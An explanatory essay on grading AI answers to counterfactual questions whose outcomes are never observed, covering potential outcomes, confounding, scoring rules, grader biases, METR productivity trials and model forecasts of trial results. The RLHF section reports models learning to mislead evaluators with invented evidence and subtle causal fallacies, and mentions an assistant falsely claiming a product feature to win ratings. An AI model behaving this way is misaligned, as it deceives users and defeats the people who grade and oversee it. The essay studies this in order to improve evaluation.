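# Judging answers to counterfactual questions when the counterfactual is never observed

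## What a counterfactual question asks and why its answer is never seen

A counterfactual question is about the outcome of an action that nobody took. Would the patient have recovered without the drug? Would the defendant have come back to court if the judge had set no bail? The term also covers questions asked before a choice, such as which of two operations would work better for a patient who can have only one. An AI system answers such questions whenever it recommends an action, because it is claiming that this action would turn out better than the others.

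A weather forecast can be checked by waiting a day, but no amount of waiting settles a counterfactual answer, because it is a claim about the difference between scenarios, at most one of which ever happens.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write such questions down in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has an outcome that would follow the action, Y(1), and an outcome that would follow without it, Y(0). Take four patients and a drug, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery:

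| Patient | Y(1), with the drug | Y(0), without it | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Ada recovers with or without the drug, Cleo doesn't recover in either case, and the drug cures Ben and Dan. The mean of the last column, 1/2, is the average treatment effect. No single patient has an effect of 1/2, because with outcomes of 0 and 1 a patient's effect can only be −1, 0 or 1.

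Nobody ever gets to see this table. If a doctor gives the drug to Ada and Ben, the hospital's records hold only this much of it:

| Patient | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 1 | ? | ? |
| Cleo | ? | 0 | ? |
| Dan | ? | 0 | ? |

Half of the outcomes are missing, so the entire effect column is empty. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. No one can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit (a person, a plot of land, a machine), or therefore the effect on that unit.

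The idea predates its name. Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, is an English translation of a Polish paper from 1923. It describes an imaginary field of many plots, with one urn for each variety of crop. Each ball in an urn is labeled with a plot and the yield that the variety would give there. When a ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, applied the same idea to studies without randomization. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalled that he learned of the 1923 definition only when the translation appeared, and that Splawa-Neyman, later known as Jerzy Neyman, did not believe in statistical inference about causes outside randomized experiments.

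Holland emphasized the word "observe" because people often know both outcomes well enough without observing both. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure what the room would have looked like otherwise. That confidence assumes that the response does not depend on when the switch is flicked (temporal stability) and that the first flick does not affect the response to the second (causal transience). If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the person would lose that confidence. Neither assumption can be made for a fourth grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic program, and no one will ever see the test score that the old program would have produced.

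### Three questions that look alike

A plain forecast, written P(Y), is only about what will happen. To forecast whether Ben will recover, a forecaster may use anything that is correlated with recovery, including a guess about what the doctor will do. The forecast can then be checked against whether Ben recovers.

"Will patients recover if we give them the drug?" is a question about an intervention. We write the probability of outcome Y under an intervention as P(Y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, regardless of what would normally have decided it. Among the four patients, the probability of recovery is 3/4 under do(drug) and 1/4 under do(no drug).

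The individual counterfactual adds a fact about the past. Ben took the drug and recovered; would he have recovered without it? His recovery shows that he is not a patient like Cleo, so the probability changes from 1/4 to 1/3, because three of the four patients recover on the drug and only Ada among them would have recovered without it. Courts ask this kind of question. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that a defendant in a civil case counts as the cause of an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

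The same note presents the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions in three layers, with association lowest, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Answers to higher questions yield answers to lower ones, but not the reverse. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that for almost every structural causal model (a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes), data from one layer, however plentiful, leave questions in the layers above undetermined.

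### Confounding

Forecasting an outcome differs from predicting the effect of an intervention when something influences both the action and the outcome. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, give a well-known example that compares open surgery for kidney stones with percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes them through a small puncture.

| Stones | Open surgery, successes | Puncture, successes |
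|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better than puncture on both small and large stones, but worse overall. This happened because doctors used puncture for about three quarters of the small stones, which are easier to remove by either method, and open surgery for about three quarters of the large ones. Stone size is a confounder, a cause of both the treatment and the result.

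An AI that had learned from these records could forecast quite accurately that a patient scheduled for the puncture has an 83% chance of success. But it would be wrong to tell a patient that the puncture is the better choice. *Causal Confirmation Measures* estimates P(success | do(x)) by weighting each treatment's success rates for small and large stones by the share of each stone size among all 700 patients, instead of the share among patients who received that treatment. The estimated success rate is then 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the puncture, nearly the reverse of the uncorrected rates.

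The correction depends on the assumption that stone size was the only common cause. If surgeons also sent frailer patients to one of the treatments, the corrected figures are wrong too, and the table would not show it. Causal work always depends on assumptions like this. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the field as one whose assumptions go beyond those needed to study associations.

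### What random assignment recovers

Random assignment removes the need to know the confounders. The records of a treatment show the average of Y(1) among the people who got it, which may differ from the average among everybody. Assigning treatment by coin toss prevents stone size, frailty or any other patient characteristic from influencing who gets it.

The four patients are few enough to check this by hand. Suppose a trial picks two of them at random for the drug. There are six equally likely picks:

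| Treated | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Ada, Cleo | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Ada, Dan | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| Ben, Cleo | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Ben, Dan | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Cleo, Dan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

The six differences average 1/2, the true effect. Every patient has the same chance of being in the treated group, so over many draws that group's recovery rate averages to the mean of Y(1) for all four patients, and the untreated group's rate averages to the mean of Y(0). A single trial this small can be off by 1/2 in either direction, but with thousands of patients the error shrinks toward zero.

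The trial cannot show which patients the drug helped. If we change the hidden table only so that Cleo, rather than Ada, recovers without the drug, the effects for Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan become 1, 1, −1 and 1. The average is still 1/2, and the recovery rates are still 3/4 with the drug and 1/4 without it. Even a trial on a million patients of these four types would produce the same two rates under either table. But the drug harms nobody under the original table and one patient in four under the changed one. A patient who took the drug and recovered had a 1/3 chance of recovering anyway under the original table and no chance under the changed one.

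*Causal models on probability spaces* (2019) makes the general point that many different sets of potential outcomes usually fit the same observations. Splawa-Neyman had already met this problem when comparing crop varieties. His formula for the error of a comparison between two varieties contained r, the correlation between their yields on the same plot. Because no plot grows both varieties, he could not estimate r directly. For the four patients, r is 1/3 in the first world and −1 in the second. Splawa-Neyman advised setting r to 1 and accepting that the resulting error estimate may be too large.

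Holland pointed out that if effects vary a great deal from unit to unit, even a carefully measured average may be irrelevant to a particular unit. Researchers can apply the average to individuals only by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. They can partly test this assumption by comparing average effects across subgroups, but even if those averages are equal, effects could still vary within each subgroup.

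### Scoring a probability

Most useful answers to these questions are probabilities, which can't be graded as simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

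The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Plain absolute error, |p − y|, lacks this property, because exaggerating can lower the expected error. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has one of 0.30.

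Studies do use improper scoring rules, sometimes on purpose. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether computer programs were correct. At full confidence, a right verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1; at 75% confidence, they earned $4 and $2; and "unsure" always earned $2. A judge who thinks the program is equally likely to be right or wrong can therefore expect $5 on average from a verdict at full confidence, but only $2 from answering "unsure". The payments were meant to discourage noncommittal answers, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidences as true probabilities.

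Every such scoring rule, proper or not, uses the observed outcome y. For an intervention, random assignment can supply that outcome. If an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of recovery on the drug, and coin flips then assign about half of them to take it, the average Brier score over that half is a fair measure of the AI's estimates of P(Y | do(drug)). For Ben's recovery without the drug, y is one of the question marks in the table, so no scoring rule can reward an honest probability.

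### Plausibility as a grade

When graders can't observe the outcome, they tend to judge an answer by how plausible it sounds. This matters more for an AI than for a human expert who gives an occasional opinion, because developers use grades to train the system as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the system toward answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can judge only plausibility, training makes the system's answers more plausible. It also makes them more accurate to the extent that raters can tell true answers from those that only sound true.

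Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF changed both human approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval of the models' output was 6 to 14 percentage points higher across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers about the passages that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The trained models had learned habits such as inventing supporting evidence and making arguments with subtle causal fallacies. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had limited time, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to other settings. Wen and colleagues could detect the shifts only because they knew the correct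 answers. Counterfactual questions have no observed answer to check against, so the same rise in approval would look like improvement.

Greater capability does not close the gap by itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 percentage points more persuasion, and special training and prompting could add more than that. The methods that raised persuasiveness also lowered accuracy. The most persuasive style of prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, so a grader who takes detail as a sign of knowledge could be misled. These models had instructions to persuade, so the result shows that persuasiveness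 and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do when a model is just answering a question.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which advisers to trust. Each participant discussed five two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. True claims were also not much more persuasive than false ones, except among participants who were already very confident. People who ask an AI what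 would have happened never see the correct answer, so they are always in the same position as the participants without feedback.

### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

Many benchmarks for language models use the word "counterfactual" differently, to mean a puzzle with an altered premise. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number" and then ask whether 6 is divisible by 2. Other items add a condition to a school arithmetic problem, or replace a piece of text in a short program and ask for the new output.

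Lin and colleagues write these puzzles in potential-outcome notation, with the original question as one treatment and the altered question as the other. The notation fits, but the fundamental problem doesn't arise, because anyone can run the program with the old text and then with the new, or rework the arithmetic under the added condition, and put both answers in the key. A high score shows that a model can follow a premise instead of repeating memorized material, but not whether it could infer how Ben would have fared without the drug. That question is counterfactual in the causal sense, about a different action in the same world, and answers to such questions are hard to mark.

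### What can stand in for the missing outcome

People who grade causal answers use several partial substitutes for the outcome they can't observe. The most common is human judgment of what would have happened. They can also check predictions against average effects from randomized trials, or get similar evidence in everyday work by letting chance pick the action or determine who sees the advice. Software allows replay, which means restoring a recorded state, changing one thing and running on from there. In an invented world, such as a simulation, someone can run every branch. Researchers can also assume a causal model and compute the answer from it, or assume less and compute only bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Consistency checks require no outcome, only several answers from the same AI that ought to agree. Researchers can also test a method on cases with known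 answers, such as one where the true effect is zero, before anyone relies on it where the answer can't be observed.

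## How people judge what would have happened

A person's opinion usually stands in for the missing outcome. For example, a doctor reviewing an AI's account of a case marks the claim that "the patient would have died anyway" according to whether it sounds right. Such graders often know how the case ended, and this distorts their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the grader has estimated the odds correctly.

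### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how the event had ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the account. For the war, the average answers were:

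| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the reported outcome gained probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave great weight to the fact that the officers learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it little.

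Some of this could be reasonable, because news of a Gurkha victory is also news about how well Gurkhas fight. That justification didn't apply in a second experiment, which asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average. A third set of students guessed the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People's memories of their own predictions shift in the same direction. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Those people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

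Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias, in settings that include labor disputes and medical diagnosis. The average effect is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) pooled 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the bias may be weaker in the cases people bring to an AI.

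Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, which examined depressive symptoms alongside the bias, may not be independent of the Brazilian study. The bias appears in most of this literature, but a particular group of graders may not show Fischhoff's 10.8 points.

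A shift of that size could affect how an AI is marked. Suppose a company launched a product in spring and it failed. The chance of failure was really 40%, and it would have been 40% in autumn too, so an AI that reports exactly this deserves full marks. A grader who knows about the failure might put the spring chance at 51%. If the grader still puts the autumn chance at 40%, a later launch will seem safer, and the AI will lose marks for not saying so. The grader may instead conclude that the product would have failed whenever it was launched. In both cases, the AI's statement that the spring launch could well have succeeded will seem wrong to the grader. Fischhoff asked only about the course events actually took, so his experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

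### Outcome bias

A grader who knows the probabilities can still unfairly judge a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told twenty students the odds and asked them to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

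Baron and Hershey had students rate a physician's decision after telling them that the risk was 8% and that the patient had died. Because the students had the figure in front of them, hindsight bias should not have led them to think the risk had been higher. The physician had known nothing more than they did, so they learned from the death only that the patient had been unlucky. Yet across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when they succeeded.

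The original study had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of every case, so some repeated their earlier rating. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the success and failure versions differed by at least 0.77 standard deviations, more than in the original study. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

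Baron and Hershey also ran a version in which people learned what the other choice would have brought. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He took the $200 and then learned whether he would have won the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The gamble's outcome didn't change how good his choice was when he made it, so graders might still misjudge the advice even if they could see the missing outcome of a single case.

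An AI that recommends the bypass operation will therefore get lower ratings for sound advice about one time in twelve, when the patient dies. Over thousands of cases this luck evens out, and ratings that partly follow outcomes will tend to favor better advice. But the ratings are still biased, because graders see only the failures of actions that someone took. When an AI advises against an operation, nobody sees the recovery that the operation would have brought. Training on such ratings could push an AI toward advice whose harms graders can't see.

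### When seeing the consequences helps

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a method of training AI systems that deliberately shows evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so an AI shop assistant that falsely claims a television has some feature can earn a high rating from a customer who believes it. In RLHS, a model first simulates what follows, such as the customer buying the television and discovering that the feature is missing, and the evaluator then rates the assistant. In simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, RLHS produced more helpful and truthful assistants than ordinary RLHF did.

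This fits with the research on bias because the evaluators in the two settings have different information. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew something that the judge doesn't. The customer doesn't know whether the television has the feature until after buying it. The students rating the bypass decision already knew everything the physician knew, so the patient's death could add no relevant information.

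When an outcome depends heavily on chance, a simulated outcome can mislead an evaluator just as a real one can. For example, an evaluator who sees a good restaurant on a bad night may punish an honest recommendation. Showing many simulated outcomes of the same advice, or their average, would reduce this problem. But simulating the purchase of one television doesn't show how the customer would have fared with another. That requires simulating the other purchase too, and the answer then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

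### Protecting graders from the outcome

Telling graders to be careful does little to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students couldn't set the outcome aside when he asked them to. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies.

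Hiding the outcome is more reliable, because a fact that graders don't know can't influence them. Fischhoff's uninformed students were in effect blinded graders. This works for judging whether an AI's advice was sound when it was given, which depends on the probability of each outcome under each action. But for individual counterfactuals, graders need to know the outcome because it is part of the question. In the earlier example of four patients, Ben's recovery on the drug raised the probability that he would have recovered without it from 1/4 to 1/3. A grader who didn't know that Ben had recovered would wrongly mark down an AI that answered 1/3.

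For such questions, a grader can first write down a probability for each outcome without knowing the result, then learn the result and revise the probabilities with a stated reason. The written record also protects against the kind of false memory that Fischhoff found after Nixon's trips. But the record must be made before the outcome is known, which rules out this method for famous historical events and most old cases.

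Graders can also list reasons why things might have gone differently. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some of them learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and had to state the probabilities they would have given without knowing it. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write one reason in favor of each diagnosis. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, likewise describe debiasing strategies as effective in various areas. The average from Guilbault and colleagues is less encouraging, but it covers many debiasing techniques, and some of them could still work. Writing down reasons takes little effort, but hiding the outcome is safer wherever the question allows it.

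All of these remedies bring a grader closer to the judgment of someone who doesn't know the outcome. They can't make that judgment accurate.

### Experts and near misses

Experts' theories about their subject influence which alternatives they find believable. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have taken another course. The experts tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently if accepting it would have weakened the theory they used to explain the past. When their own forecasts failed, they tended to protect the theory by saying that the predicted event had almost happened. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who liked simple explanations and settled conclusions.

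For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence is robust has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to war, and someone who thinks deterrence is fragile has a reason to insist that it did. Nobody can rerun the crisis to find out who is right. Tetlock's result therefore can't show that any particular expert was wrong, only that experts' answers depended on what they already believed. (IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, later tested counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds, where researchers can run the other branch.)

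If experts of this kind grade an AI, its scores will depend partly on which experts are chosen. Graders who share a theory will agree with one another, and their agreement may look like accuracy. An AI trained on their ratings would learn their theory along with their actual knowledge. Choosing graders with opposing theories exposes the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### Developers' estimates against a randomized trial

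Researchers can seldom check people's counterfactual estimates against a measurement, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did so for programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly all tasks, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and afterwards estimated how much time AI had saved them.

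Because of the coin flips, comparing the two sets of tasks gives AI's average effect. The percentages from the trial, applied to a task that takes an hour without AI, give these times with AI:

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for the one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
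| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured in the trial | +19% | 71 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down, but they believed afterwards that it had sped them up. Working both with and without AI had barely changed their minds. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even at 2%, their final estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points. The developers were experienced and were judging their own recent work on projects they knew well, so they had more information than a grader who reads an AI's account of someone else's work.

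The trial had few participants, relied on their own reports of their working times, and covered only large, mature projects. It tested the developers' estimates of an average effect, so it can't show how well they judged any one task.

The slowdown result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks that began in August 2025. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers. The confidence intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones, so both include zero.

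The true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate, because some developers and tasks were missing from the comparison. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made these problems worse. METR (2026) concluded that the data are only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown.

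The developers' forecasts in the second trial may still have contained useful information. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large time savings. If that difference is real, people can misjudge the size of an effect and still have some idea of where it is larger. A grader with that ability could help rank an AI's answers even if they couldn't tell whether its numbers were right.

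Surveys continue to produce much higher figures than trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower figures, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had designed two of the questions about value to be nearly equivalent, but they produced noticeably different answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. AI tools had improved a great deal since that trial, so the error of about 40 percentage points it measured can't simply be subtracted from the survey figures.

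A language model can make the estimate instead of a person. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from coding agents by having a model estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI. METR warned that the resulting time savings overstate the gain in productivity. People use AI for tasks they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with, such as building a convenient but unnecessary tool, so even a correct estimate of how long a task would have taken can include hours that nobody would have spent.

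Comparisons with no AI are becoming harder to run because fewer people are willing to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that avoided this problem by giving everyone an AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fixing the task in advance also prevented participants from holding back the work they least wanted to do with the weaker model. Because the pilot only compared the two models, it does not show how long the same people would have taken with neither.

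## Forecasting the results of trials before they are published

METR's first trial revealed the developers' mistake because assigning tasks by coin flip let the researchers measure the average effect and compare it with the developers' estimates. Other randomized trials can test an AI's causal forecasts in the same way. The AI reads the plan for a trial and forecasts how much the treatment will change the average outcome. The researchers later publish the effect they measured, and the AI's error is the difference between its forecast and that effect.

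Forecasting trial results is practical because economists register trials publicly before they have results. A pre-registration is a dated description of a planned study. Some researchers attach a pre-analysis plan, which specifies in advance the outcomes they will study and the statistical methods they will use.

People can make such forecasts too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

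Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions about as well as human experts did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported that a language model was 78% accurate on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas. But they took those experiments from well-known economics papers, which the model may have read in training, so a fair test needs results that it can't have seen.

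### From 100 records to 1,459 questions

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used only studies whose findings first became public in 2026. The studies' plans came from the American Economic Association's trial registry and from the Open Science Framework, another public registry. Of 100 candidate records, 39 papers had new enough results and detailed enough plans. All but two used some form of randomization.

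| Stage | Papers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| New results and a detailed plan | 39 | – |
| Questions written from the plans | 39 | 14,103 |
| Questions matched to a reported result | 39 | 5,307 |
| Results convertible to a common unit | 39 | 3,171 |
| Treatment effects only | 39 | 3,068 |
| Main sample | 36 | 1,459 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Both models worked from the plans and did not have the results papers. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. There were about 360 questions per paper because Vivalt included subgroups, secondary outcomes and later follow-ups.

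Most of the questions had no single matching number in the results paper. When there was one, the match was scored from 0 to 100 and checked twice more for material mismatches, such as a result for a different group or period. Vivalt kept a question only if its match scored at least 60 and neither check found a mismatch. This removed 1,549 of the 3,068 targets, about half. Vivalt also dropped 60 questions about how an effect varies with a continuous characteristic, but dropping them made almost no difference to the errors.

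The matching and screening were done without knowledge of the forecasts. Otherwise, the results could easily have been biased, because a paper often reports several similar numbers, such as an effect after six months and another after a year. Someone who knew that the model had forecast the smaller number could choose it as the better match, or reject a pair because the forecast had missed. Blinding doesn't make the surviving questions typical, though, because they come from studies that reported roughly what they had planned to, and those studies may be easier to forecast.

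### How close the forecasts came

Vivalt gave the plans and questions to six models, with no web access or other tools, and judged each model only on results released after its training cutoff. The outcomes ranged from purchases to loneliness, so Vivalt converted the effects to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. If half of a shop's visitors normally buy something, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a rise of 5 percentage points is an effect of 0.1 SD.

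GPT-6 Astra had the latest cutoff, April 30, 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median absolute error was 0.053 SD and its mean squared error was 0.021. Small errors are easy to achieve when most effects are small, so Vivalt compared Astra with two simple rules. Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040. Predicting the mean effect of the other papers gave 0.035, even though that rule used results that no forecaster had at the time. The mean squared errors give each paper equal weight, however many questions it has.

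Vivalt also tried a stronger rule on older data. For 47 combinations of a treatment and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrollment, the rule predicted each study's result from a meta-analysis of all the others. After rescaling to match the size of the 2026 effects, its mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the two sets of studies cover different subjects. None of these comparisons involves human forecasters.

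Astra's mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever of the 21 papers was left out, so the result does not depend heavily on any one study. On the same 862 questions, four of the older models had errors between 0.023 and 0.024 and GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030, so earlier models already achieved most of Astra's accuracy.

The models also gave an 80% interval for each result. For five of them, the interval contained the reported effect 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, close to the intended 80%. For GPT-5.1, the figure was only 65.3%. Errors tended to be larger where the intervals were wider, so an interval's width gave some indication of which forecasts not to trust. This could be the most useful finding for someone who wants a forecast about an action that nobody will test.

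### Subtracting the noise in the trial

A trial's reported effect is an estimate of the true average effect. If the researchers repeated the trial with new participants, they would get a slightly different number, and the standard error (SE) measures how much such numbers would vary. So even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported one.

Suppose the reported effect equals the true effect plus random noise, with mean zero and variance SE². If the forecast is independent of that noise, its expected squared error is

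(forecast − true effect)² + SE².

Subtracting SE² from the observed squared error therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the part that is the forecaster's fault:

(forecast − reported effect)² − SE².

If the forecast is 0.10 and the trial reports an effect of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.06, the squared error is 0.08² = 0.0064. Subtracting the expected contribution from noise, 0.06² = 0.0036, leaves a corrected error of 0.0028. If the trial had reported 0.12 instead, the corrected error would be 0.0004 − 0.0036 = −0.0032. A single forecast can't have a negative squared error, so the correction is useful only when averaged over many forecasts.

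Vivalt could apply it to 538 of Astra's questions, from the 19 papers with usable standard errors:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

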